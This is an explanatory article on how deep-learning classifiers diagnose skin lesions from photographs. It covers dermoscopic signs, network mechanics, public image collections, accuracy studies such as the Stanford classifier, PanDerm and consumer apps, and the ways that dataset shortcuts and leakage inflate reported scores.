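# Skin-lesion diagnosis by deep learning: what is known about the image features behind the diagnoses

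## How does a network turn a photograph of a skin lesion into a diagnosis?

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a mole, spot or growth and returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list, such as melanoma or harmless mole. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers using photographs labelled with doctors' diagnoses. Developers choose the photographs, the list of diagnoses and the layout of the arithmetic, but the features that raise or lower the scores emerge from training. A feature is a property of the image, such as a colour, a texture, a clinical sign or a ruler at the edge. Readers cannot tell from a high accuracy figure which features a network uses.

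### Lesions, biopsies and two kinds of photograph

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment. It accounts for about 1% of skin cancers, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *Common Moles, Dysplastic Nevi, and Risk of Melanoma*, but it can spread to the lungs, liver, bones or brain. Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma do not arise from melanocytes. They are the most common skin cancers and kill a much smaller share of patients than melanoma does, as Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses*.

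All of these have benign lesions that look like them. An ordinary mole, or nevus, is a cluster of melanocytes. A dysplastic nevus is a larger mole with mixed colours and an edge that fades into the skin, and it can look very like an early melanoma. A seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth of the outer skin, and a dermatofibroma, a firm benign nodule, can also look very like one. Amelanotic melanomas have little or no pigment and can be mistaken for harmless pink bumps.

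The reference diagnosis comes from a biopsy, in which a doctor removes all or part of the lesion and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. The National Cancer Institute calls this the only way to diagnose melanoma. But doctors don't biopsy every mole that looks harmless. *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2019) cites a study in which 29% of patients had complications after a skin biopsy, mostly infections. Many "benign" labels in image collections are therefore based on weaker evidence than a tissue examination.

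A clinical photograph shows what the naked eye sees and can be taken from any distance with any camera. A dermoscopic photograph is taken through a dermatoscope, a handheld instrument with its own light source and, in the version *Dermoscopy for the Family Physician* describes, tenfold magnification. It shows structures in and just beneath the outer skin that the naked eye misses. The two kinds of picture look so different that a network that does well on one may not do well on the other.

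### The signs that doctors score

*Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry* reports that a group at New York University proposed the ABCD rule in 1985 to help doctors distinguish melanoma from similar-looking lesions with the naked eye. The letters stand for asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation, and a diameter above 6 mm. An E for "evolving" came later. Current clinical advice in *Atypical Moles* combines the five letters with the "ugly duckling" assessment, in which the doctor looks for the mole that differs from the patient's others. A program that receives one cropped photograph cannot use the E or the ugly duckling assessment.

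Dermoscopy has an ABCD rule of its own, with a different D. The doctor scores asymmetry from 0 to 2 (the number of axes across which the lesion fails to match), border from 0 to 8 (the number of eighths in which the pigment stops abruptly), colours from 1 to 6, and dermoscopic structures from 1 to 5. The tutorial *ABCD Rule* gives the total dermoscopy score as

$$\text{TDS} = 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D.$$

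A lesion that scores below 4.75 counts as benign, one above 5.45 as highly suggestive of melanoma, and one in between as suspicious. One melanoma in the tutorial has asymmetry 2, border 5, five colours and four structures, for a score of 2.6 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 2.0 = 7.6. A nevus with no asymmetry, two colours and two structures scores only 2.8, even with the full eight points for its border. Asymmetry has the largest weight because it was much more common in melanomas. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* reports that in the original study 96% of melanomas were asymmetric on both axes, compared with 24% of benign lesions.

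The seven-point checklist is a list of named signs. Atypical pigment network, blue-whitish veil and atypical blood vessels earn two points each. Irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular blotches and regression earn one each, and a total of three makes the lesion suspect. (The Glasgow seven-point checklist, which Mevorach and colleagues list separately, is another thing altogether and includes itching, oozing and change in size.)

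Four of these signs recur throughout the research on classifiers. Pigment network is a mesh of brown lines around paler holes. Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues (2021), in *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, define it as atypical when the lines vary in colour, thickness and spacing and lie unevenly across the lesion. Irregular streaks are brown to black lines of uneven length at the lesion's edge, separate from the network. A blue-whitish veil is an irregular blue patch under a whitish, ground-glass haze. The patch looks blue because of the pigment's depth. Stolz and Kunz explain in *ABCD rule* that melanin looks blue-grey in the upper dermis and brown or black nearer the surface. Regression means that part of the lesion has faded, leaving white scar-like areas or a peppering of blue-grey granules. According to De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, in *Seven Point Checklist*, the white areas correspond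 to fibrous tissue and the granules to melanophages, cells that have taken up pigment.

Stolz and Kunz report that the ABCD rule caught 98% of melanomas and cleared 90% of nevi on the test half of the 157 lesions from which it was developed. In *Epiluminescence microscopy for the diagnosis of doubtful melanocytic skin lesions*, Argenziano, Fabbrocini and colleagues (1998) found that on 342 doubtful lesions the same rule caught 85% of melanomas and cleared 66% of benign lesions, while their new seven-point list caught 95% and cleared 75%. Experts who judged the whole pattern without scoring it caught 91% and cleared 90%. They cleared far more benign lesions than either list did, though they missed slightly more melanomas than the seven-point list, so they were responding to more than the named signs.

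The signs also do not always appear. Tognetti and colleagues had 106 dermatologists assess 268 early melanomas chosen because they were hard to tell from dysplastic nevi. Depending on the area of the body, the dermatologists recorded an atypical network in 72 to 81% of their readings and a blue-white veil in only 34 to 41%. A classifier that relied only on the veil would miss most melanomas of this kind, even if it detected the veil perfectly.

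### One image through a convolutional network

The standard design for image classification through the 2010s was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns by sliding small filters over an image, layer after layer. Inception v3, a Google design used in many skin studies, takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels as its only input. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives the lesion as 268,203 numbers.

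A filter is a small grid of weights. Suppose a three-by-three filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The network places it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight in the same position, and adds up the results. Over skin of even brightness, the sum is 0. Over a boundary where the left side is dark (0.2) and the right side is light (0.8), it is 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8. Sliding the filter across the image produces a grid of sums called a feature map, with high values wherever the image changes from dark to light from left to right. The network then sets negative values to zero and passes the map to the next layer.

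A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each of which produces its own map. The filters of the next layer take all those maps as input, so they can respond to combinations, such as edges that form a line or lines that form a mesh. Between some layers, a pooling step replaces each small block of a map with its largest or average value. This shrinks the maps and discards exact positions. Inception v3 eventually turns the photograph into 2,048 maps of eight by eight values, then averages each map to get one number.

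Those 2,048 numbers, $h_1$ to $h_{2048}$, go into a linear layer. For each diagnosis $k$ it computes a raw score, the logit:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,h_j.$$

The dermoscopic ABCD rule also compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Unlike the network's 2,048 unnamed numbers, each letter in the rule stands for a feature that a doctor can look up.

Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$. With logits of 2 for melanoma, 1 for nevus and 0 for basal cell carcinoma, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A melanoma probability of 0.67 does not necessarily mean that two thirds of the lesions with this output are melanomas.

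### Where the filters come from

No one writes the filters by hand. They start as random numbers, or as numbers from an earlier training run, and gradient descent adjusts them. The network processes an image with a known diagnosis, and a loss function measures the error, usually as $-\ln p$ of the correct diagnosis. If the lesion above is a melanoma, the loss is 0.41. If it is a basal cell carcinoma, to which the network gave only 0.09, the loss is 2.41. Calculus then yields, for every weight in every layer, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

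$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. The computer repeats this over many thousands of batches of images.

Kawahara and Hamarneh describe training as a search for the model and weights that minimise the error between predicted and true diagnoses. The error term can also include a penalty on the weights. Standard training uses only images, diagnoses and weights, not named features such as "pigment network". In an older type of pipeline that they also describe, the software outlined the lesion, measured colours and shapes that its designers had specified, and kept the most useful of these. Anyone could therefore read the list of candidate features.

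Medical images are scarce, so developers rarely start from random weights. They take a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs of things like dogs, cars and furniture. They then replace its last layer with one that outputs skin diagnoses and continue training, a process called fine-tuning. The 2017 Stanford classifier that made the field famous was fine-tuned from such a network (Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed, 2021, *Deep Learning Based Decision Support for Medicine*).

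In *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) used this procedure to separate dermoscopic images from close-ups and overviews in a set of more than 30,000 pictures. They labelled 1,501 pictures by hand and used them to fine-tune an Inception v3 network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it in 20 passes with batches of 64 images, starting at a learning rate of 0.0003 and cutting it tenfold twice. The network correctly classified 98.68% of the images kept out of training. It learned to separate the types from the labels, without a definition of a close-up, but the labels don't show which differences between the types it used.

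A network can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the diagnosis in the training images but are unreliable elsewhere. In the final HAM10000 collection, 3,954 images came from one camera system, the MoleMax HD, and of these 3,720 show nevi and 24 show melanomas. Rosendahl's practice in Australia supplied 2,259 images, of which 342 show melanomas. If MoleMax images have a recognisable look, that look predicts "nevus" in this collection, and gradient descent will strengthen a filter for it just as it would strengthen one for a clinical sign.

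### Transformers and pretraining without diagnoses

Many newer models use a vision transformer instead of sliding filters. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights that depend on the patches' content. The left edge of a lesion can therefore affect the numbers for the right edge in the first layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers to combine information from distant parts because each filter covers a small neighbourhood. The last step is usually still a linear layer with one logit per diagnosis.

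Networks can also learn from images without diagnoses through self-supervised pretraining, in which the training targets come from the images themselves. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this method to train PanDerm, the foundation model described in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. They started with a transformer already trained on ImageNet and gathered 2,149,706 unlabelled pictures, including clinical and dermoscopic photographs, crops from whole-body photographs and microscope slides. During training, the software hides half the patches of each image. The transformer processes the visible half, and a second module predicts numerical descriptions of the hidden patches. The target descriptions come from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained to match pictures with captions, which receives the whole image. Training reduces the gap between PanDerm's descriptions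 and CLIP's for both hidden and visible patches.

The network learns diagnoses after pretraining, in one of two ways. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole transformer, while a linear probe leaves it frozen and fits only a weighted sum of its outputs. Yan and colleagues found a linear probe sufficient for most of their tasks. With a probe, the labelled images determine only how much weight each output gets, and the features come from pretraining. The developers shaped those features by choosing the pretraining images and using CLIP as the teacher, but here too, no one specified them as clinical signs.

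### Present, encoded, used

Claims about what a classifier "looks at" tend to blur three statements.

A blue-whitish veil is *present* if it appears in the photograph, which dermatologists judge. It is *encoded* if someone can read it from the network's internal activity, for instance with a linear probe that predicts "veil" or "no veil" from the 2,048 numbers. It is *used* if changing the veil changes the network's output.

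A network does not necessarily encode every feature present in a photograph. Tschandl and colleagues cropped many of their images to 800 by 600 pixels. Shrinking such an image to 299 by 299 leaves fewer than a fifth of the pixels, so a fine dot can disappear before the network's first filter processes the image.

A network can encode a feature without using it in its diagnosis. Suppose a network ended in two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with a melanoma logit of $3h_1 + 0h_2$, and $h_2$ rose whenever a ruler was in the picture. A probe could detect rulers perfectly from $h_2$, but $h_2$ would have no effect on the logit. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes that predicted skin type, age and sex from networks' numerical descriptions of skin images. That alone does not show that any diagnosis depends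 on a patient's sex.

In 2018, Van Molle and colleagues, whose results Lucieri and colleagues summarise, made an early attempt to see what a skin classifier encodes. They laid a CNN's feature maps over the input images and found separate maps that responded to surrounding skin, hair-like shapes, variations in lesion colour and lesion borders, but none for the usual dermoscopic criteria. This is suggestive, but a network can encode a criterion across many maps, and a map that responds to hair may have little effect on the diagnosis.

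Use is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires an intervention that changes only the veil. This is difficult because other features share the veil's colour and texture.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears. If 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18 of the melanomas and 98 of the 980 benign lesions. Fewer than one in six of its 116 alarms is a melanoma. In a test set with 500 melanomas and 500 benign lesions, nine out of ten of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Plain accuracy is a worse guide, since a program that called all of the first 1,000 lesions benign would score 98%.

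Both measures depend on a threshold, the score above which a lesion counts as suspicious. Lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 20 melanomas and 980 benign lesions make 19,600 pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means the classifier ranks 18,620 of them correctly. Kawahara and Hamarneh caution that a model can have a high AUC and still give wrong answers at the threshold used in practice.

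### The image collections

Most of the research uses a few public image collections. The largest source of dermoscopic images is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which also supplies images for the field's yearly competitions. Tschandl and colleagues counted 13,786 dermoscopic images in the archive as of February 2018, and all but 893 showed nevi or melanomas.

The HAM10000 dataset, built to be more varied than earlier ones, contains 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven classes, from Vienna and Queensland. Nevi still make up 6,705 of them, compared with 1,113 melanomas and 514 basal cell carcinomas. Pathology confirmed only 53.3% of the diagnoses. The rest rely on follow-up that showed no change, agreement between two experts, or confocal microscopy, which images living skin at nearly single-cell resolution.

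Derm7pt comes from a teaching atlas of 1,011 cases, nearly all with both a clinical and a dermoscopic photograph. The dataset is valuable because its labels cover every sign on the seven-point checklist. Kawahara and Hamarneh count 252 melanomas and 195 lesions with a blue-whitish veil.

Fitzpatrick17k holds 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 conditions, taken from two online atlases. The photographs are labelled by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports that two dermatologists checked 504 of the images and judged 3.4% mislabelled and only 69.0% clearly diagnostic. Removing duplicates cuts the set to 11,394 images, according to *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026). SkinCon, a subset of 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images, has dermatologists'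 labels for 48 clinical concepts.

In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a small dataset with unusually well-checked diagnoses. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) describes it as 656 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, in three groups by skin tone. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) explains that its makers deliberately included extra images from the light and dark ends of the skin-tone scale.

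That enrichment addresses a shortage of images of skin types V and VI. Gröger and colleagues combined 29 public collections, with 1.1 million images in all, and estimated that 5.8% show skin of these types. Most of the images had no skin-type label, so they used a model to fill in the missing labels. They also found that several collections with different names are nearly indistinguishable in content, including an ISIC competition set and a related hospital archive. A developer who trains on one and tests on the other may report an external test (one using images from a source that supplied no training images) when the test is effectively internal.

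## How accurate are these classifiers, and on which images?

Skin-lesion classifiers score almost perfectly on some images and barely above chance on others, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which images the classifier received and what it had to decide. Even one model's performance can vary widely between related tasks. Yan and colleagues report that, on crops from whole-body photographs, PanDerm had an AUC of 0.98 for telling nevi from other spots but 0.71 for predicting which lesions clinicians had selected for dermoscopy.

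### The Stanford classifier of 2017

*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) popularised the claim that a network can match dermatologists. The team gathered 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases from 18 online collections and Stanford's medical centre; earlier studies had typically used fewer than a thousand images. They fine-tuned all the layers of an Inception v3 network.

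The diseases were arranged in a tree, with broad groups at the top and single diseases at the tips. A procedure moved down the tree and stopped at any branch with fewer than 1,000 images, which produced 757 training classes, such as amelanotic melanoma. The probability of melanoma as a whole is the sum of the probabilities of all the classes beneath it. Training on the fine classes improved accuracy at sorting images into nine broad disease groups to 55.4%, compared with 48.9% for a network trained on the nine groups directly.

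Two dermatologists who sorted a sample of the same images were 53.3% and 55.0% accurate. With only three groups (benign growths, malignant growths and everything else), the network was 72.1% accurate and the dermatologists about 66%. Esteva and colleagues called these figures inconclusive because many of the labels were dermatologists' opinions, not biopsy results.

The comparison that made headlines was narrower, with only biopsy-proven lesions and two possible answers. One set had 135 photographs of carcinomas and seborrhoeic keratoses, another 130 photographs of melanomas and nevi, and a third 111 dermoscopic images of melanomas and nevi. Between 21 and 25 dermatologists viewed each set and, for each image, chose either to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on all three sets, and for most of the dermatologists, there was a threshold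 at which the network did better. On larger sets, with 1,942 images in all, the AUC changed by less than 0.03.

Diagnosis in a clinic is harder than these tests. Every lesion in the melanoma sets was known to be melanocytic, so the program excluded all other classes, and mistaking a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma could not lower the network's score. The team also removed blurry and distant photographs from the test sets, though they kept them for training. They said the classifier still needed testing in a real clinical setting, on the full range of lesions seen there.

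Other researchers could not easily repeat the work because the training images were never released. Esteva and colleagues say the test images are available from the ISIC archive and an Edinburgh image library, so *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* goes too far in claiming that the data were never released and that the result is impossible to reproduce.

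A classifier can also match doctors and still make many errors. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists a later comparison, led by Tschandl, in which 95 readers and two combined networks judged lesions from several sources, including rare diagnoses. The networks detected 80.5% of the cancers and correctly identified 53.5% of the benign lesions, compared with 77.6% and 51.3% for the readers. The review rates the two as comparable, and both mistook nearly half of the benign lesions for cancer.

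### PanDerm's benchmarks and reader studies

PanDerm is a much larger effort, pretrained on two million images from 11 sources. About 35% are crops from whole-body photographs, 25% microscope images of tissue, 21% clinical photographs and 18% dermoscopic images. Yan and colleagues tested the model on 28 benchmarks, from diagnosis to predicting whether a melanoma would spread. It beat the other pretrained models on nine of ten public sets of skin-growth images, with a lead of 4.7% on HAM10000 and 9.0% on PAD-UFES-20, a set of clinical photographs. These figures compare PanDerm with other models, so we can learn little from them about how often it is right.

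The three reader studies compare PanDerm with people. In the first, seven dermatologists and five trainees viewed series of dermoscopic images showing the same lesions over time. PanDerm recognised 69 of 89 melanomas from the first image in the series, and the human readers recognised 29. That count leaves out false positives, but PanDerm also had higher overall accuracy, beating the average reader by 10.2% and the best reader by 3.6%. It had been fine-tuned on other lesions from the same hospital's collection, which gave it an advantage.

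In the second study, 41 clinicians diagnosed dermoscopic images from the 2018 ISIC competition, choosing among seven diagnoses. They were right 69% of the time on their own and 80% of the time when they could see PanDerm's probabilities. PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time.

The third study covered 128 skin conditions in clinical photographs. With PanDerm's help, 37 readers had the right diagnosis among their top three in 63.4% of cases, up from 54% without it. On a four-point scale for the first-choice diagnosis, readers with help averaged 3.08 and PanDerm alone averaged 3.6, so the readers would have scored higher by always copying the model's first choice. Yan and colleagues suggest that the readers followed its advice selectively.

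### The same model on harder cases

In 2026 a French-led group tested PanDerm more realistically. Luc Thomas, a dermatologist in Lyon and one of the group's leaders, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that most earlier comparisons between doctors and machines were unfair to the doctors. His group already had a test for dermoscopy students that covered far more than melanomas and nevi, including very rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma. He persuaded AI developers to enter their programs.

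*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,117 cases from this test. A total of 652 physicians completed 1,092 rounds of 100 cases each. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that every case came with a clinical photograph, a dermoscopic image and the patient's history, and that image quality varied as it does in practice.

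Across nine diagnostic categories, doctors with more than ten years of experience were right 74.2% of the time. PanDerm, using only dermoscopic images, scored 72.2%, about the same as doctors with three to ten years of experience. Doctors with less than one year of experience scored 59.1%, and an older convolutional network scored 56.7%, below every group of doctors.

PanDerm's 72.2% is well below the 81% from the ISIC images. The newer test had more categories, rarer tumours and rougher photographs, and how much each contributed is unknown. The doctors' average differed much less, at 69% in the earlier study and 65.9% in this one. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different doctors, but it suggests that the ISIC images suited the model better than they suited the doctors.

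PanDerm did far better when it only had to distinguish benign from malignant lesions, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.78 for the readers' consensus. This is compatible with its 72.2% in the nine-way test because many wrong diagnoses still correctly identify the lesion as benign or malignant. Suppose a model gives a basal cell carcinoma a probability of 0.40 for squamous cell carcinoma, 0.35 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.25 for all the benign diagnoses together. Its first choice is wrong, but the malignant diagnoses add up to 0.75, so the lesion still ranks above most benign ones, and the doctor would still remove it. Similarly, calling a dermatofibroma a nevus is an error only in the nine-way test, because both are benign.

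A model with a high AUC can still miss many cancers. LaGrego reports a specificity of 94% for PanDerm and a balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, of 0.82. This implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so PanDerm missed roughly three cancers in ten at the threshold used. The readers had a specificity of 65% and a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which implies a sensitivity of about 65%. That figure averages readers of all experience levels, and the most experienced caught more cancers than PanDerm did. PanDerm would also catch more at a lower threshold.

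The model did worse when it also received the clinical photographs and patient details, scoring 66.3% across the nine categories. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the researchers' likely explanation that the model had trained on close-up clinical photographs, while those in the test were more distant and cluttered. The cancers that both versions missed seemed to be disproportionately acral (on the hands or feet). The researchers suspect that public image collections contain too few acral melanomas.

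### An old design against general-purpose models

People can now also show a photograph to a general-purpose language model. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (October 2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch compared two of the strongest such models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an Inception v3 network, the design that Esteva and colleagues had used. He fine-tuned the network for about twenty minutes on 68,011 images from the ISIC archive. He then gave all three programs a clinical and a dermoscopic photograph of each of 200 lesions, with six diagnoses to choose from. One of the six was actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn into squamous cell carcinoma.

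| Biopsy diagnosis | Lesions | Inception v3 correct | GPT-6 Astra correct | Claude Fable 5.1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Nevus | 50 | 37 | 16 | 33 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 26 | 13 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 125 | 84 | 85 |

The overall gap, 62% against 42%, is too large to be due to chance with 200 lesions. The melanoma row can't be used to rank the programs, because 13 and 11 out of 30 are too close.

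The network had an advantage because its training images and the test lesions both came through the ISIC archive. Lynch removed every photograph of a test lesion or test patient from the training set, but the remaining images may have come from the same cameras and clinics as the test images. The language models had no special training for the task, and Lynch ran them at default settings with one prompt, so better prompting might raise their scores.

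The kinds of error matter as much as the totals. GPT-6 Astra gave the diagnosis "basal cell carcinoma" for 75 lesions when only 25 were, and 14 of those 75 were melanomas. Those 14 patients would be diagnosed with the wrong cancer but would still be sent for treatment. The Inception network misclassified 17 melanomas, labelling eight of them as nevi and six as seborrhoeic keratoses, both of which are harmless. The six seborrhoeic keratosis errors could not have occurred in the 2017 Stanford comparison, where the program considered only melanocytic diagnoses.

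All 200 lesions had been biopsied, including the benign ones. Doctors cut out moles that look worrying, so the set is harder to classify than a random sample of moles.

### Apps and devices

Consumer apps do worse still. Murad Alam of Northwestern University led a test of ten AI skin-cancer apps available in April 2026, using two photographs from each of 193 patients. *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026) gives the main figures from the results, which appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The apps' sensitivity for cancers and precancerous lesions ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, and their specificity from 0 to about 80%. Two apps had a sensitivity of at least 90%, but neither had high specificity.

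The apps' sensitivity for melanoma alone ranged from 0 to 100%. The two apps that caught every melanoma had a specificity of no more than 15%, meaning they also flagged at least 85% of the lesions that were not melanoma. An app that flagged every lesion would have the same 100% sensitivity.

A favourable headline can leave out a similar trade-off. HealthDay's *AI-based medical device has high accuracy for skin cancer* describes a test of DERM+, a program that analyses smartphone photographs taken through a dermoscopic lens. It detected 93.7% of melanomas, 99.2% of basal cell carcinomas and all the squamous cell carcinomas, but correctly classified only 24.4% of the 479 benign lesions, or about 117, as benign. Doctors had selected all of these lesions for biopsy, so clearing 117 might have spared some patients a procedure. But the program would also have cleared about eight of the 126 melanomas.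 The figures exclude 82 images that failed the program's quality check.

### What inflates a score

Repeated images of the same lesion are the simplest cause of inflated test scores. HAM10000 has 10,015 images of only 7,470 lesions. If a developer splits the images at random, some lesions will have photographs in both the training and test sets, and the network can recognise them without having learned anything general about melanoma. Suppose a network correctly classifies 70% of new lesions and 99% of those it has already seen. If a fifth of the test images show lesions from the training set, it will score 76%.

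To avoid this, Esteva and colleagues used file data, the source of each image and a search for near-identical pictures to link photographs that might show the same lesion or patient. They then put each linked group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Pretraining on web images can also leak test images into training. Yan and colleagues point out that an earlier skin model, SwAVDerm, was pretrained on web images that included pictures from ISIC and DermNet, two collections that researchers also use for testing. They pretrained their own model, PanDerm, mostly on private collections to reduce this risk. But its main screening test used patients from two Australian cohorts that had also supplied pretraining images, so the test was not external.

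The choice of cases can raise or lower a score. Lesions labelled benign without a biopsy, which are common in HAM10000, tend to look plainly benign. A set of only biopsied lesions, like Lynch's, leaves out those easy cases. Shortcuts such as rulers and ink marks can also raise a score.

Then there is rarity. The ISIC competition set of 2020 has 584 melanomas among 33,126 images, so calling everything benign would be 98.2% accurate. Rarity also affects training. A network that ignored these images and gave each one a melanoma probability of 1.8% would have an average loss of

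$$-(0.018 \ln 0.018 + 0.982 \ln 0.982) \approx 0.09,$$

compared with 0.69 for a network that always answered 50%. Most of the possible improvement in the loss therefore comes from learning that melanoma is rare. Developers often compensate by giving melanomas more weight in the loss or by showing them to the network more often.

Screening whole bodies makes the imbalance far worse. Yan and colleagues' screening collection had 216 malignant lesions and 197,716 benign ones. PanDerm's screening system caught 89.3% of the malignant lesions in the test portion and found at least one in 79 of 80 patients. The staff who do this work had recommended 8,913 lesions for closer examination. The system recommended only 3,498, but even if those included all 216 malignant lesions, about 94% would be false alarms.

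### Uncommon diseases and darker skin

A classifier can only output diagnoses on its list. A network trained on seven other diagnoses will label a Merkel cell carcinoma as one of those seven, sometimes with high confidence. Developers can add an "other" category, but it is hard to train one for diseases missing from the training data. Practical Dermatology's *Apps to detect skin cancer not ready for prime time* reports that algorithms were right only 6% of the time when the diagnosis was missing from their training.

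In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers on their Diverse Dermatology Images, which include uncommon diseases and a wide range of skin tones. The classifiers' AUCs were roughly 0.9 on their original test images but between 0.56 and 0.67 on the new ones. The AUC of DeepDerm, which was modelled on the 2017 Stanford classifier, fell from 0.88 to 0.56. Part of the drop came from the type of image rather than the patients, because one of the three classifiers had been trained on the dermoscopic images of HAM10000 and the new images were ordinary clinical photographs.

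All three classifiers did worse on skin types V and VI than on types I and II, and none reached an AUC of 0.6 on the darker skin. The researchers had matched the two groups of patients by type of diagnosis, age and sex, so a different mix of diseases is unlikely to explain the gap. Each group had only about 50 cancers, so the figures are rough. Dermatologists who judged the same photographs also did worse on dark skin. The gap closed when the researchers fine-tuned classifiers on some of the new images, which suggests that a shortage of training images was a main cause.

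Rikhye and Lin (2024) studied why classifiers lose accuracy on clinical photographs from new sources and found that the mix of skin conditions mattered more than the patients' demographics. This is consistent with the 2022 result, because the mix of conditions can account for most of the drop in accuracy between a familiar clinic and a new one while accuracy still differs between skin tones within each clinic.

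Yan and colleagues found that PanDerm's accuracy was stable across skin tones, although they had not balanced its training images. They caution that they mainly measured overall accuracy, not accuracy for each disease. A model could have the same overall accuracy on dark skin but miss more melanomas there if it did well on common rashes. McNulty notes that the patients in the French test were largely of European origin, so that test can't settle the question either. PanDerm seemed prone to miss acral melanomas in that test, and these make up a much larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin.

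## Can a classifier score well without using the lesion?

A network that never receives the lesion can still rank melanomas above benign lesions much better than chance. A Brazilian group showed this in 2019 by blacking out more and more of each photograph. Their experiment proves that something around the lesion predicts the diagnosis, but people often cite it wrongly as proof that a network given the whole photograph ignores the lesion.

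### Blacking out the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, took 2,594 dermoscopic images of melanomas, nevi and seborrhoeic keratoses from the ISIC archive and made three altered copies of each. In the first, they turned every pixel inside the lesion's outline black. This removes colour and all the dermoscopic signs, but the network can still detect the lesion's asymmetry, border and size from its silhouette. In the second, a black rectangle covers the silhouette, leaving only the lesion's rough size. In the third, the rectangle is at least 250 pixels wide and high in an image of 299 by 299. Over a centred lesion, it hides 70% of the image and leaves a frame of skin about 25 pixels wide.

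They then fine-tuned a separate Inception v4 network for each version of the images and tested it on images of the same version. Over ten random splits of the data, the average AUC was 0.863 for whole images, 0.773 with the lesion blacked out, 0.771 with the rectangle and 0.711 with the large rectangle. The last figure means that the network ranked a melanoma above a benign lesion in 71 of 100 pairs when given little more than a frame of skin. As a check, they also trained and tested a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.50.

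Bissoto and colleagues compared these scores with a benchmark in which 157 German dermatologists had an AUC of 0.67, and called it shocking that a network did better without the lesion. The comparison means little, because the dermatologists judged 100 other images from the ISIC archive, 80 of nevi and 20 of melanomas, and had not just studied thousands of labelled pictures from the same archive. The choice of images can also change a human score greatly. Bissoto and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.917 for doctors' seven-point checklist scores on 872 images from the teaching atlas behind Derm7pt. Nobody knows how dermatologists would have done on the 2,594 images in the erasure experiment, with or without the lesions.

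The larger problem is that the erasure experiment trained a separate network on each version of the images. The network that scored 0.711 could learn only from the frame, while the network trained on whole images could also learn from the lesion and might have given the frame no weight at all. Under the earlier distinction between present, encoded and used information, the experiment shows only that predictive information is present around the lesion. Showing that a network trained on whole images uses this information would require changing the surroundings in the images it is given.

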